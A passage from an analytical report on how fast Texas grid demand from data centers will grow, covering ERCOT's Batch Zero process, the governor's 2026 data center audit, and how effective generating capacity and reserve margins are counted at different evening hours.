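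If other demand grows by 2.3% a year, the rate in ERCOT's baseline after 2026, Ascend's total leaves about 20 GW for new large loads. That is 10% of the 200 GW, the same share Goldman assumed. Ascend used a different method, so its result gives Goldman's assumption some support, but only if Ascend is right about how fast Texas can build power plants.

Ascend Analytics also has a commercial interest in the subject. It published *ERCOT Load Continues to Reach Record Highs* on a website where it sells market forecasts, help with choosing data center sites and software for battery owners. Its customers include developers, utilities and banks. Batteries earn more when supply is tight and prices are volatile, so Ascend's predictions of scarcity warrant more caution than its demand forecast, which is well below ERCOT's.

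Goldman's May analysis uses national rates. In the past, about 72% of data centers scheduled to open within four quarters opened on time. Goldman assumes about 60% for capacity scheduled over the next year and 50% over the next two years. These rates are far higher than 10% because Goldman's database of individual data centers is much more selective than a queue, which includes sites where nobody has started work. Applying 50% to the utilities' 200 GW would add 100 GW by 2030, more than the entire grid's record demand.

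The national rates give a minimum estimate for Texas. Developers have scheduled more than 8.5 GW of data centers to open there in 2027. If half of that opens on time and runs at 70% of capacity, it adds at least 3 GW of demand. Adding 3 GW a year for four years, plus 2.3% annual growth in other demand, gives a peak of about 112 GW in 2030. The actual peak is likely to be higher, because projects that miss their opening date often open later and developers keep adding new ones.

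The table converts each estimate to annual growth from the 2026 peak of 91.1 GW. The 138 GW is an adjusted ERCOT figure that Utility Dive cited alongside Ascend's estimate. It seems to come from ERCOT's 2025 forecast, because the accompanying utilities' total for 2030 is 208 GW, far below the 320 GW in the April 2026 forecast.

| Estimate | How it treats requests | Peak demand | Growth per year |
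|---|---|---|---|
| ERCOT, April 2026 | Counts all of them | 368 GW in 2032 | 26.2% |
| ERCOT, 2025 transmission plan | Discounts officer letters | 159 GW in 2031 | 11.8% |
| ERCOT, July 2026 | Probably counts base load in full and nothing else | 175 GW in 2032 | 11.5% |
| ERCOT, adjusted forecast | Discounts the utilities' total | 138 GW in 2030 | 10.9% |
| Ascend | Limits them to available supply | 120 GW in 2030 | 7.1% |
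| Goldman's national rates, applied to Texas | Counts half of scheduled construction | At least 112 GW in 2030 | At least 5.2% |

All but the lowest estimate exceed the 6% growth that Goldman expects in effective capacity. ERCOT's estimates are the highest, partly because it has to plan power lines. A shortage of lines takes a long time to fix, so it makes sense to plan for more demand than is likely. Estimating the reserve margin requires the most likely figure instead.

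Some evidence points to more than Ascend's 20 GW. AEP Texas has 41 GW of contracted load additions through 2030, 88% of them data centers, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. If half of that load connects by 2030 and uses 70% of its capacity, this one utility would add about 14 GW. AEP Texas warns that the timing depends on whether resources are available.

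### A procedure, with an example for 2030

One percentage for the whole queue treats a campus that is ready to switch on like an application with no engineering study. A better method is to sort the projects by how far they have got and then work out the new demand at each stage:

**New demand = requested load × share of it operating by 2030 × share of full size reached × share in use at the peak**

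The total for all stages, plus the demand expected from everyone else, is the forecast peak.

The stages come from Vegas's July count. The example subtracts 6 GW from the 65 GW of base load because some of those sites may already be running and therefore be included in the 2026 peak. It assumes that half of the remainder will be operating by 2030, in line with Goldman's rate for the next two years. Goldman's rate counts only projects that open on time, so including late ones could raise it, but it also comes from a stricter list and a shorter period.

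The other rates are judgments. Batch Zero will allocate capacity to the studied load for 2028 onward, and ERCOT doesn't expect a final transmission plan until fall 2027. If construction then takes up to two years, many of these sites would open in late 2029 at the earliest, so the example assumes a rate of 10%. It assumes 1% for projects outside Batch Zero, which have to wait for the next batch, which ERCOT hopes to launch around June 2027. For the undecided projects, it assumes 30%.

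Base load sites will have had more time to grow, so the example assumes that they reach 75% of full size by summer 2030 and that the other sites reach 50%. It also assumes that every site uses 70% of the capacity it has opened.

| Stage in July 2026 | Requested load, GW | Operating by 2030 | Full size reached | In use at the peak | New demand, GW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base load, less 6 GW | 59 | 50% | 75% | 70% | 15.5 |
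| Undecided | 25 | 30% | 50% | 70% | 2.6 |
| Studied load | 114 | 10% | 50% | 70% | 4.0 |
| Outside Batch Zero | 294 | 1% | 50% | 70% | 1.0 |
| Total | 492 | | | | 23.1 |

Other demand grows 2.3% a year, from 91.1 GW to 99.8 GW in 2030. Adding 23.1 GW of new large loads brings the 2030 peak to about 123 GW, so the peak grows 7.8% a year. The new large loads equal 4.7% of all the requests in the table and about 12% of the 200 GW that Goldman used. Goldman's 10% assumption is therefore reasonable for the utilities' total but would be far too high for the whole queue.

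Two checks suggest that the example is plausible. For base load, the three percentages multiply to 26%, close to the 27.6% that ERCOT used for data centers in officer letters. Anyone who prefers ERCOT's figure would need to substitute it for all three percentages, because its second factor probably covers some of the same gap between requests and actual use. The example also requires developers to open about 33 GW of capacity in four years, or a little over 8 GW a year, which is ambitious but less than they have scheduled in Texas for 2027.

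The estimate depends most on how much of the base load is operating by 2030. If only a quarter is, the peak is 115 GW and demand grows by 6.0% a year, no faster than Goldman expects effective capacity to grow. If three-quarters is, the peak is 131 GW and demand grows by 9.4% a year. Doubling the rate for studied load, from 10% to 20%, adds only 4 GW to the peak.

The choice of baseline has a similar effect. Replacing the example's 99.8 GW of other demand in 2030 with the 107 GW in ERCOT's April forecast would raise growth from 7.8% to 9.4%. A shortage of power plants would make growth lower than estimated, because the procedure assumes that every finished site can get electricity.

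ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail its eligibility check, and any that drop out should be subtracted from the base load before a percentage is applied. The 50% rate might then be too low, since the remaining projects would have shown ERCOT evidence of contracts, equipment orders and control of their land.

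## How Texas checks which data center requests are real

ERCOT's next demand forecast will count only the large loads that qualify as base load in Batch Zero. Its accuracy will depend on how well Texas can tell data centers that will be built from those that exist only as applications. The legislature set stricter rules for applicants in 2025, ERCOT changed how it studies their requests in June 2026, and the governor ordered an audit in August.

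### Why studying requests one at a time failed

ERCOT and the utilities used to study each large load separately. Engineers added the new site to a computer model of the grid, looked for lines and transformers that would overload, and listed the upgrades the site needed. The results were valid only while the surrounding grid stayed as modeled. ERCOT (2026) found that each new large project could invalidate the studies of projects further along, which led to costly restudies and delays.

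Suppose part of the grid can carry another 500 MW. One developer asks for 400 MW and another for 300 MW. Each request fits when engineers study it alone, but together they exceed the limit by 200 MW, so engineers have to repeat at least one study. If the first developer then drops out, the new study is wrong too, because the second developer no longer needs an upgrade.

Engineers can manage this with a few dozen applicants. ERCOT reportedly designed the process for 40 to 50 projects but received 225 new requests in 2025. Going from 50 projects to 225 raises the number of possible pairs from 1,225 to 25,200. Most pairs are too far apart to affect each other, but the number that do rises about as steeply. Speculative requests add to the work because each one changes the results for nearby projects until the developer withdraws it.

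Inside Climate News' *Texas to Study ‘Batch Zero’ of Data Centers by Late Summer* reports that the data center industry agreed ERCOT needed to study projects together, but that there was tension over how to do it.

### What SB6 requires of developers

Requesting power used to be cheap, so developers lost little by asking for too much or in too many places. SB6 made it more expensive by requiring the PUCT to write connection standards for sites of 75 MW or more, with financial and disclosure requirements. These requirements are meant to improve planning and reduce the cost of lines that go unused, according to The Energy Mag's *Texas Regulators Approve ERCOT Batch Process for AI Data Center Power Requests* (2026).

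Under the law, a developer must tell the utility about any substantially similar request elsewhere in Texas and describe its backup generators. It must also show that it controls the site, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and put up financial security. The fee is trivial for a campus costing billions of dollars, so the financial security and proof of site control matter more.

AEP Texas, one of the state's large utilities, already applies criteria of this kind. According to Data Center Frontier, it requires proof of financial capability or commitment, upfront money for construction, an ERCOT study fee, site control, and disclosure of planned power sources and overlapping requests. AEP Texas has 41 GW of SB6-compliant load under contract through 2030, almost half of the grid's record demand. If one utility's customers can meet the criteria with that much load, the criteria can't be enough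 on their own to show what will be built.

The PUCT set out the details in a proposed rule, Project 58481. It was taking comments until April 17, 2026, according to a report from the University of Texas at Austin. ERCOT was already writing the rules for Batch Zero by then. In April, ERCOT (2026) said it intended to use the PUCT's draft standards as Batch Zero's eligibility criteria. The utility company AEP objected that copying the draft's financial terms created regulatory risk, since the PUCT hadn't settled them. ERCOT kept the criteria while it waited for guidance from the commissioners.

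The PUCT had good reason not to wait for a finished rule, because applications were arriving faster than it could write one. When it approved Batch Zero in June, SB6's main ideas took effect for the projects most likely to connect first.

### How Batch Zero works

In Batch Zero, ERCOT puts all eligible large loads into one model of the grid and works out how much power each can draw. ERCOT's *Batch Study Update* (2026) describes the steps, from eligibility rules to a plan for new power lines. The dates below come from ERCOT's presentations and notices, and the later ones could still change.

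| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| July 10, 2026 | Qualifying study complete and dynamic model submitted |
| July 24, 2026 | Last eligibility documents submitted, and financial security confirmed by the utility |
| September 3, 2026 | ERCOT announces conditional classifications, originally due August 7 |
| April 9, 2027 | Study results, with a yearly allocation for each project |
| About June 2027 | Developers commit to their projects or leave |
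| Fall 2027 | Final transmission plan |

A project needs a qualifying study from the old process to be eligible. ERCOT stopped reviewing those studies on July 10 and allowed no extensions. Developers requested 41 exceptions to the eligibility rules. ERCOT decided not to advance the 21 requests about the study requirement, but it was willing to consider nine about the deadline for financial security.

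The developer must also supply a dynamic model, which simulates how the site would behave during a grid disturbance. Sites that already draw power or have already been included in one of ERCOT's quarterly stability assessments are exempt.

Developers must then post security of $50,000 per MW, or $50 million for a 1 GW campus. Jessie Horn, senior counsel at the PUCT, called it an incentive to "rightsize" a project, according to Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott’s Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December*. A developer that needs 300 MW but requests 500 MW must post another $10 million.

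That should deter a speculator who has an option on some land and no backers, but it is less likely to deter a large technology company. If a data center costs $10 million per MW before any computers are installed, the security is 0.5% of that cost, which may be reasonable for a chance at scarce grid capacity.

E&E News' *Texas grid plan sets up data center scramble* reported that sites left out of Batch Zero might wait years for approval, and that ERCOT had proposed largely nonrefundable fees for those that wanted an early study. The fees would discourage weak applications, but the possibility of a long wait gives undecided developers a reason to apply anyway.

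ERCOT then sorts the projects that pass into base load and studied load, which it also calls allocated load. Base load keeps its capacity, while studied load competes for what is left and may get all of its request, part of it or nothing until a later batch. If ERCOT moves a project from base load to studied load, the developer can dispute the decision and has seven business days to make up any shortfall in its security.

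The distinction matters a lot to developers. For example, ERCOT provisionally classified a 466 MW expansion of Ionic Digital's campus in Ward County as base load, according to The Energy Mag's *Ionic Gets Provisional ERCOT Status for 466-MW Texas Expansion*. If the status becomes final, Ionic won't have to compete for that capacity. Ionic plans to raise the site's demand to 700 MW by the end of 2027, but the classification doesn't authorize it to start drawing the extra power.

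In April 2027, each project is due to receive an allocation for every year from 2028 to 2032. A campus that asked for 600 MW might be offered 150 MW in 2028, 400 MW in 2030 and the full amount in 2032, as utilities finish new lines. Customers can reduce the grid capacity they need by generating power on site. They can also connect before the lines are finished if they let ERCOT reduce their power use when nearby lines are congested.

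Developers that decide to go ahead must then post security and prove that they control the site. ERCOT repeats the study with only these committed projects and plans power lines for them. The commitment requirement will probably be a better test of which projects are real than anything in 2026, because developers will know how much power they can have, in which year, and roughly what the connection will cost. A developer that has been holding several sites open will have a strong reason to choose between them.

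### What eligibility proves

In July, Vegas counted about 205 GW in 326 projects as eligible for Batch Zero, after excluding the 274 GW without a qualifying study and the 20 GW without a dynamic model. The eligible total is still more than twice the record peak. It is also about twice the "roughly 100+ GW" that ERCOT, in its monthly report for June, predicted would qualify as base or studied load. The threat of a long wait may explain part of the difference, because it gave developers a reason to finish their studies before the deadline.

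The July count showed only that each project had a study and had submitted a model if it needed one. ERCOT hadn't yet finished checking contracts, land or money. A completed study means engineers have worked out what a site would need from the grid. This is useful for planning but is little evidence that anyone will pay for the site.

By August 20, ERCOT had reviewed 290 of the models and found about 18% acceptable. Developers had 24 days to correct the others or leave Batch Zero. Some of the failures may reflect inexperience with a new requirement rather than speculative projects, because developers had submitted their data in widely varying ways.

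The screening can also exclude serious projects. A well-funded developer that applied in spring 2026 had only a few months to complete a qualifying study, while a weaker project that applied in 2024 had two years. The 274 GW without a study is therefore less mature, on average, than the eligible load, but some of it will be built.

Eligibility also doesn't guarantee that a project will get power. Data Center Frontier points out that even a conditional classification, the next step, doesn't guarantee that a project will get transmission capacity or permission to start, or that it will be built. Batch Zero allocates transmission capacity but does not procure power plants, so a project could receive its full allocation for 2030 even if Texas had too little generation to serve it on a hot evening that year. Batch Zero can therefore improve the demand side of Goldman's calculation, but a project's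 allocation doesn't show that the reserve margin will be adequate.

### The governor's order of August 3

Governor Greg Abbott told the PUCT and ERCOT to audit all data centers in the connection process before any more of them moved forward. Projects that don't meet state requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", according to the Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026). The order, which builds on a letter from June, also requires each project to provide information on five subjects:

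- tax breaks, grants and other public money it receives or expects
- its yearly and peak electricity use, and any power it will generate itself
- its water use, water sources and cooling technology
- steps to limit noise, light, traffic and other effects on neighbors
- its owners and whoever controls it

Abbott said in his letter that some data centers had failed to comply with a PUCT survey about water and power, according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott's Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT* (2026). Inside Climate News reported that only 28 companies had responded to the survey, which was sent out in April.

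ERCOT (2026) announced the same day that it would not issue the classifications due on August 7. It also paused the Batch Zero study and stopped giving data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more permission to start drawing power. The last step had the most immediate effect, because 17 sites needed only that permission. The pause didn't apply to sites that already had permission, to other kinds of large customer, or to data centers between 25 and 75 MW, which connect through their local utility. In April, 157 data centers and crypto mines of that size were waiting to connect, with a combined load of about 8.8 GW.

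### How the PUCT let processing continue

ERCOT's rules set fixed deadlines, and a long pause would have made projects miss them through no fault of their own. On August 10, ERCOT asked the PUCT for three exceptions, which the PUCT granted on August 20.

One exception let ERCOT issue conditional classifications and make them final after the audit. Another let conditionally classified base load enter the quarterly stability assessments. In these, ERCOT checks that the grid will remain stable as new plants and large customers connect, and a large load can't start until it has been through one. ERCOT expected six projects, with about 2.0 GW, in the August assessment and up to 17, with 6.9 GW, in November's. Their developers hope to start them in the first half of 2027. Without this exception, the projects would have missed those dates even if they passed the audit. The remaining exception gave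 developers the usual 24 days to fix their models when ERCOT was late telling them about a fault.

Paperwork and some studies continued under the order, but no new large data center could get permission to switch on. News and legal summaries gave seemingly conflicting accounts of this. Octus, a financial news service, wrote that every project in the pipeline was on hold until December, while the law firm Pillsbury told clients that projects could continue to advance. Gibson Dunn is right that the order is not a moratorium on development, since developers can still build, but the 17 finished sites had to wait at least four months for permission to switch on.

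ERCOT sent utilities the conditional classifications in early September. *Batch Zero Conditional Classification issued to Transmission and/or Distribution Service Providers* (2026) lists the conditions a project might still have to meet: passing the audit, correcting its model, or obtaining an exception from the PUCT. ERCOT also found that some projects submitted as already running did not qualify as such. It planned to ask the PUCT to let them reapply under another category and gave them 14 business days to send new documents.

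### What the audit checks

ERCOT had planned a similar check before the order. Under its July schedule, it would have asked a sample of developers for documents between September and April. The audit instead covers every project in Batch Zero that isn't yet drawing power, and it comes before the final classification. Pillsbury estimated that this includes 250 to 300 projects totaling roughly 200 GW.

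Checking every request instead of a sample matters because most of the eligibility rules had relied on the developer's word. In July, developers signed legal declarations that they had ordered equipment or hired a contractor, and ERCOT can now ask for the contracts. The table shows some of the requirements. Projects can qualify in several ways, so not every project has to meet all of them.

| Requirement | What ERCOT received at first | What it may ask for in the audit |
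|---|---|---|
| Control of the site | Deed, lease, purchase agreement or option | Site design |
| Equipment that takes 18 months or more to arrive | Declaration | Purchase orders and delivery schedules |
| A customer that will use the power | Declaration | Electric service agreement or binding contract |
| A general contractor | Declaration | The contract |
| Site approvals | Declaration | Permits, orders and resolutions |
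| Financial security | Utility's confirmation | Letter of credit or bank statement |
| Similar requests elsewhere | Developer's own disclosure | Nothing listed |

Purchase orders and customer contracts are the best evidence that a request is real, because a developer loses money by breaking them. Site control is weaker evidence because an option agreement counts, and an option can cost a small fraction of the land's price.

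The last row shows a serious gap. ERCOT's list gives no examples of documents for checking what a developer says about duplicate requests, which are one of the main reasons the queue exceeds real demand. ERCOT could compare applications itself, and the ownership information Abbott demanded should make it easier to spot one company behind several projects in Texas.

ERCOT also plans to visit some of the base load sites that developers hope to start before April 2027. If it finds an inconsistency, it must give the developer a chance to explain. A project that fails the check, or whose developer doesn't respond, will lose its place in Batch Zero.

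The information about water, subsidies and neighbors goes into a separate community impact review. ERCOT planned to send the review's survey to more than 400 data centers, including medium-sized ones outside Batch Zero (Weber, 2026, *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers*). Abbott's order would deny connection to projects that don't comply, but the only consequence in ERCOT's plan is that a confidential version of its report will identify them.

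The survey could still improve demand forecasts. Developers have to state their expected peak and yearly electricity use, which ERCOT can compare with the capacity they requested. If a developer requested 1,000 MW but expects to use 650 MW, the lower figure would be a better basis for forecasting its demand than any average rate.

### What the report will settle

ERCOT scheduled both reports, one on eligibility and one on community impact, for December 10, 2026, and the PUCT is due to discuss them on December 17. On December 7, The Dallas Focal's *ERCOT to Release Audit on AI Data Centers' Impact* (2026) reported that the release would come later that week, so there were no findings yet.

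The most useful number will be the amount of base load left after disqualifications, because ERCOT intends to count all of it in the forecast. The Batch Zero total matters less because ERCOT might allocate much less to studied load than developers requested. A small number of disqualifications would be hard to interpret, since it could mean either that the projects are sound or that developers can satisfy the rules without being certain to build.

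The audit has also tightened the study's schedule. ERCOT was supposed to start the study by September 2, which would have left 31 weeks before the results are due on April 9, 2027. If it waits for final classifications after the PUCT's December meeting, it will have about 16 weeks. ERCOT didn't ask for a later date in August, but said it might have to.

### Who supports the checks

Several developers, including Skybox Datacenters and the bitcoin miner Mara, quickly committed to the governor's standards, and power companies endorsed ERCOT's batch process, according to Patel (2026) in *More Data Center Operators Commit to Abbott's Texas Standards*. Such support makes sense for well-funded, advanced projects, which Pillsbury expects to benefit if the audit removes speculative ones competing for the same grid capacity.

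Critics mostly object to the data centers themselves, or to how long the state took to act. In a June poll by the University of Texas and the Texas Politics Project, 56% of respondents opposed building data centers in their communities, Inside Climate News reported. State Representative Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who ran against Abbott for governor in November, called the audit late and said Abbott could have called the legislature into session to pass new laws. She also accused him of inviting data centers to Texas and taking millions of dollars from their executives. Aaron Games, a cattle rancher from Burnet County, told a legislative hearing that he didn't want a power line for data centers to cross his family's land. Better screening might help him if it leads to fewer power lines, but it doesn't help people who live beside a data center that passes.

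The timing of the pause invited suspicion because no new large data center could be approved to start until after the election. Chad Seely, ERCOT's senior vice president for regulatory policy, told the PUCT that ERCOT was doing work earlier than it had planned. The July schedule supports his account for the eligibility check, but not for the community survey, which came from the governor.

The audit may also reduce demand by delaying projects. Pillsbury advises developers and lenders to consider making financing and major equipment orders conditional on successful verification. A developer that follows this advice will order transformers and switchgear months later, so its data center will open later even if ERCOT finds nothing wrong with it.

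## How to count the generation that will be available

In July 2026 the Texas grid had about 193 GW of rated capacity, including a few plants about to open. ERCOT expected only 97 GW to be available at 9 p.m., the hour it considered riskiest, mainly because the sun would have set, the wind would be moderate, and batteries would be partly empty. Both figures come from ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026), which ERCOT publishes two months ahead.

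### From rated to effective capacity

ERCOT estimates how much power solar and wind farms will supply by simulating what they would have produced in the weather of every year since 1980 and taking the median for each hour. In July, the solar median falls from 29.3 GW in the hour ending at 6 p.m. to 10.1 GW in the hour ending at 8 p.m. and 0.6 GW in the hour ending at 9 p.m. Wind usually picks up in the evening, and ERCOT counted 16.0 GW of it at 9 p.m. That may be too high, since the median in ERCOT's risk simulation for the same hour is 13.7 GW.

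For batteries, ERCOT looks at stressful days in the same month of the previous year, such as the day of highest demand. It works out how much power batteries could have supplied in each hour with the charge they had left, then divides that by their rated capacity. The result partly reflects how owners chose to run their batteries, since they could have sold less power earlier if they had expected high prices at 9 p.m.

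They couldn't have held back without limit, though, because batteries store only a few hours of energy. The proposed batteries in Vegas's July presentation have 171 GW of power and 410 GWh of storage, enough for 2.4 hours at full output. A 100 MW battery with the same duration, starting at 6 p.m., can supply 100 MW until about 8:25 or 60 MW until 10.

The output available from gas plants depends much less on the hour. ERCOT counted 52.8 GW of the 69.2 GW installed because hot air lowers the plants' output, factories use much of the power from their own gas plants, and some units can serve a neighboring grid instead. ERCOT subtracts breakdowns and maintenance separately, and expected them to remove 6.6 GW of gas, coal and nuclear capacity in July. It counted 93% of the capacity of new turbines (422 of 456 MW), a higher share than for the older fleet.

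The table shows the share of rated capacity that counts as available at each hour. The 6 p.m. figures for solar, wind and batteries come from *Summer Outlook*, Shuvo's (2026) presentation for Texas RE. He gives them for the peak hour without stating a clock time, but his solar rating fits ERCOT's median for 6 p.m. The August figures come from ERCOT's *Monthly Outlook for Resource Adequacy (MORA)* (2026) for that month.

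| Resource | Rated capacity, July 2026 | 6 p.m., summer peak | 9 p.m., July | 10 p.m., August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 38.2 GW | 74% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Wind | 40.6 GW | 23% | 40% | 38% |
| Batteries | 19.9 GW | 94% | 38% | 23% |
| Gas | 69.2 GW | about 76% | 76% | 76% |

### The same new plants at 6 p.m. and 9 p.m.

According to Shuvo, Texas gained 8.8 GW of solar and 6.7 GW of batteries between the summers of 2025 and 2026. Multiplying those additions by the ratings above shows how much they help at each hour.

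| New since summer 2025 | Rated, GW | Effective at 6 p.m., GW | Effective at 9 p.m., GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 8.8 | 6.5 | 0.1 |
| Batteries | 6.7 | 6.3 | 2.5 |
| Total | 15.5 | 12.8 | 2.6 |

The new plants count as supplying about as much power as a dozen large nuclear reactors at 6 p.m. and as much as two or three at 9 p.m. The batteries can't supply the amounts counted for both hours on the same evening, because a battery that runs at 94% from 6 p.m. is empty well before 9.

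Data centers are pushing the riskiest hour even later. ERCOT moved it to 10 p.m. in its August outlook because newly connected large loads keep demand high for longer, which leaves less charge in the batteries. In September, evening demand falls faster and the riskiest hour moves back to 8 p.m., according to ERCOT's *MORA September 2026* (2026).

### What developers have built and proposed

ERCOT reports that developers added more than 16 GW of supply in 2025, mostly batteries and solar. Staff of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) put supply growth in Texas at about 26 GW in the year to summer 2026, according to *The power grid passed its report card but read the fine print*, by the law firm Foley. The two counts cover different periods, and FERC's may include parts of Texas outside the ERCOT grid.

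The queue of proposed plants is almost as large as the queue of data centers. At the end of June, the plant queue held 1,949 requests totaling 463 GW: 171 GW of batteries, 162 GW of solar, 78 GW of gas, 48 GW of wind and 5 GW of other sources. A month later the total had fallen to 457 GW, but gas had risen to 80 GW, according to ERCOT (2026).

Texas connects plants quickly because of a policy called "connect and manage". Many US grid operators study how a new plant would affect lines across the region, and the plant may have to wait and pay for upgrades far from its site. ERCOT concentrates on the local connection, lets the plant start without waiting for upgrades to the wider grid, and orders plants to reduce output when lines are congested. Aurora Energy Research (2025), a consultancy, credits this approach with enabling rapid growth in demand. It also found that Texas added renewables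 faster than any other organized US market between 2020 and 2024, but with considerably lower operating reserves.

Some connected capacity can't reach customers when they need it. In its July outlook, ERCOT simulates cuts to coastal wind output on evenings when supply is tight, because lines from South Texas toward San Antonio could overload. A new transmission project should relieve that bottleneck by summer 2027. FERC's *Summer 2026 Assessment* (2026) found that reserves were adequate in normal conditions but warned of possible trouble in western ERCOT in extreme conditions.

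Most proposed plants won't open soon, and many never will. Most of the queue is at an early screening stage, according to Texas RE's *Capacity, Demand, and Reserves Report*, and ERCOT leaves those projects out of its reserve margins. The Sierra Club lists about 60 GW with signed connection agreements and opening dates by 2030, which is 13% of the June queue. Four more years at the 2025 pace would add 64 GW, or 14%. Together, these figures suggest that about a seventh of the queue will open by 2030, though neither is a historical completion rate.

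### Does effective capacity grow by 6% a year?

The amount of new capacity needed to meet Goldman's 6% annual growth depends on the hour. Combining Shuvo's ratings for solar, wind and batteries with ERCOT's July figures for everything else gives about 132 GW of effective capacity at 6 p.m. in 2026. Growth of 6% a year would require 7.9 GW in the first year and an average of 8.7 GW a year until 2030. At 9 p.m. the starting point is 97 GW, so the same growth would require 5.8 GW in the first year and an average of 6.4 GW a year. Both averages are smaller than the additions of 16 GW a year.

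Recent additions easily pass the test at 6 p.m. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets and enforces grid reliability standards, found that ERCOT's expected resources at the summer peak grew by 12% in a year, according to Shuvo. Part of that growth came from raising the share of battery capacity that counts at the peak from 80% to 94%, which added 2.2 GW without any new batteries. Even so, new solar and batteries alone added about 11%.

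At 9 p.m. the same additions increased supply by less than 3%. New gas plants would raise that figure, but Shuvo describes the year's growth as mainly solar and storage.

The next table applies the ratings to every project on the Sierra Club's list that has a signed agreement and an opening date by 2030. It uses the 93% rating for new gas turbines and assumes every project opens on time.

| Signed projects due by 2030 | Rated, GW | Effective at 6 p.m., GW | Effective at 9 p.m., GW |
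|---|---|---|---|
| Solar | 26.2 | 19.3 | 0.4 |
| Batteries | 21.2 | 20.0 | 8.0 |
| Wind | 8.3 | 1.9 | 3.3 |
| Gas | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Total (rounded separately) | 60.3 | 45.4 | 15.8 |
| Needed for 6% growth a year | | 34.7 | 25.5 |

Effective capacity would grow by 7.7% a year at 6 p.m. but by only 3.8% at 9 p.m. Goldman's 6% is therefore too low for 6 p.m., when Texans use the most power, and too high for 9 p.m., when the grid is most likely to run short.

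The 9 p.m. result makes Goldman's warning look stronger. In ERCOT's July forecast, demand at 9 p.m. is 91% of the day's peak. The earlier example for 2030 had 99.8 GW of ordinary demand at the peak and 23.1 GW of new large loads. If ordinary demand falls to 91% of its peak by 9 p.m. and the large loads draw as much as before, total demand would be about 114 GW. The signed projects would bring supply to 113 GW, so the reserve margin would be slightly below zero even if no plant broke down. The same calculation for 2026, starting from the actual peak, gives a margin of 17%.

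This estimate does not predict blackouts in 2030, because developers will sign more agreements by then, especially for batteries and solar, which they can build faster than gas plants. Batteries could also save more of their charge. If the 2030 fleet of 42 GW stored 2.4 hours of energy, it could run at 60% of its rating for four hours instead of supplying 38% at 9 p.m. That would add 9.4 GW and raise the margin to about 7.5%. But the estimate assumes that every signed project succeeds and that no existing plant closes, while the Sierra Club's list shows 3.1 GW less coal by 2030.

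### ERCOT's and NERC's reserve margins

ERCOT's main publication on the subject is the Capacity, Demand and Reserves report (CDR), which usually appears in May and December. It gives reserve margins for five years, both at the hour of peak demand and at the hour of peak net load. ERCOT (2025) considers the peak net load hour a better guide to risk. ERCOT skipped the May 2026 edition because the PUCT was still deciding on a demand forecast, so the latest is from December 2025.

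That edition is the source of the 18.3% margin for summer 2026. ERCOT (2026) blamed the decline to below zero from 2028 on demand growing faster than new dispatchable plants, which it can turn up or down on request. Warnken and Olson (2026) give the high demand forecast behind the margins in *NERC & ERCOT Reliability Assessments*:

| Summer | Demand at the peak, GW | Demand at the net-load peak, GW |
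|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 94.2 | 81.4 |
| 2027 | 103.7 | 91.1 |
| 2028 | 120.9 | 108.3 |
| 2029 | 127.9 | 115.5 |
| 2030 | 138.0 | 126.2 |

In this forecast, peak demand grows by 10% a year and demand at the net-load peak grows by 11.6%. Demand at the net-load peak grows faster because data centers add about as much demand at night as in the afternoon, and total demand at night starts lower.

In this report, ERCOT applies stricter criteria to new supply than to new demand. It counts a proposed plant only if the developer has signed a connection agreement, told the utility to start building the connection, and paid or secured the money for it. Gas plants also need air permits. But 28 of the 48 GW of new large loads in the 2030 forecast come from officer letters, which don't require a signed agreement. Developers also have time to propose and finish more plants before 2030. The negative margins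 therefore show what would happen if the forecast demand arrives and developers stop signing connection agreements for new plants, but they are a poor estimate of the most likely outcome.

Slower demand growth would raise the margin considerably. If peak demand grows by 7.8% a year from the actual 2026 peak, as in the earlier example, it reaches 106 GW in 2028 instead of 121 GW. With the capacity in the CDR, the margin that year could be as high as 14%, depending on how far below zero ERCOT's own figure was. A 14% margin would be above ERCOT's old benchmark of 13.75% but well below the provisional 22% (Hanson, Lackey and Warnken, 2026, *July 2026 Update to WMS*).

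The CDR also counts capacity more cautiously than NERC does. An 18.3% margin on 94.2 GW implies no more than about 111 GW of effective capacity, compared with the 132 GW calculated above for the same hour. Much of the difference probably comes from batteries and solar. ERCOT now rates resources in the CDR by their effective load carrying capability, which is the amount of perfectly reliable capacity that would prevent the same shortages. Analysts calculate it by simulating the grid with and without the resource. A battery that is full at 6 p.m. and empty at 10 p.m. is rated well below 94%, because many of the shortages come later.

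ERCOT's monthly outlooks use another method. The margin was 41.3% for July, at 9 p.m. with demand of 74.6 GW, and 16.1% for August, at 10 p.m. with demand of 86.0 GW. The drop is mostly due to higher demand, after ERCOT updated its forecast in late May. Both margins make supply look more ample than it is, because ERCOT subtracts emergency measures from demand and doesn't subtract plant outages from supply. With the usual formula, the August margin is 7.1%. After normal outages, ERCOT's figures leave only 147 MW of spare supply, or 0.2%, although ERCOT could call on another 4.2 GW before declaring an emergency. ERCOT put the chance of an emergency at 10 p.m. on the peak day at about 6%, compared with 0.2% for July.

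NERC was more optimistic about summer 2026. It estimated a 0.43% chance of an emergency at 9 p.m., down from 3.1% a year earlier, and credited new batteries for the drop. It assumed demand would peak at 83.2 GW in normal weather and 90.4 GW in heat expected about one year in ten, but the July record exceeded both. NERC's low estimate is therefore better evidence of how much batteries helped than of how safe the grid was.

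For later years, NERC's latest assessment with results for Texas, from 2025, found no shortage at the traditional afternoon peak. It did find risks on summer evenings, worst at 9 p.m., and on winter mornings and evenings (Henry, in *2025 Long-Term Reliability Assessment*). Its demand forecasts date from the first half of 2025. Warnken and Olson note that newer forecasts for ERCOT showed slower growth in the next few years because developers had delayed or canceled data centers.

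The grid can have sufficient operating reserves even when the margin is low. According to Texas RE, it did at the August 2024 peak, when the actual margin was about 6.6%.

ERCOT planned to publish the next CDR in December 2026, with scenarios in which large loads cut their use under SB6 (Hobbs (2026), in *System Planning and Weatherization Update*), but ERCOT first needs the delayed demand forecast.

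### What holds back gas plants

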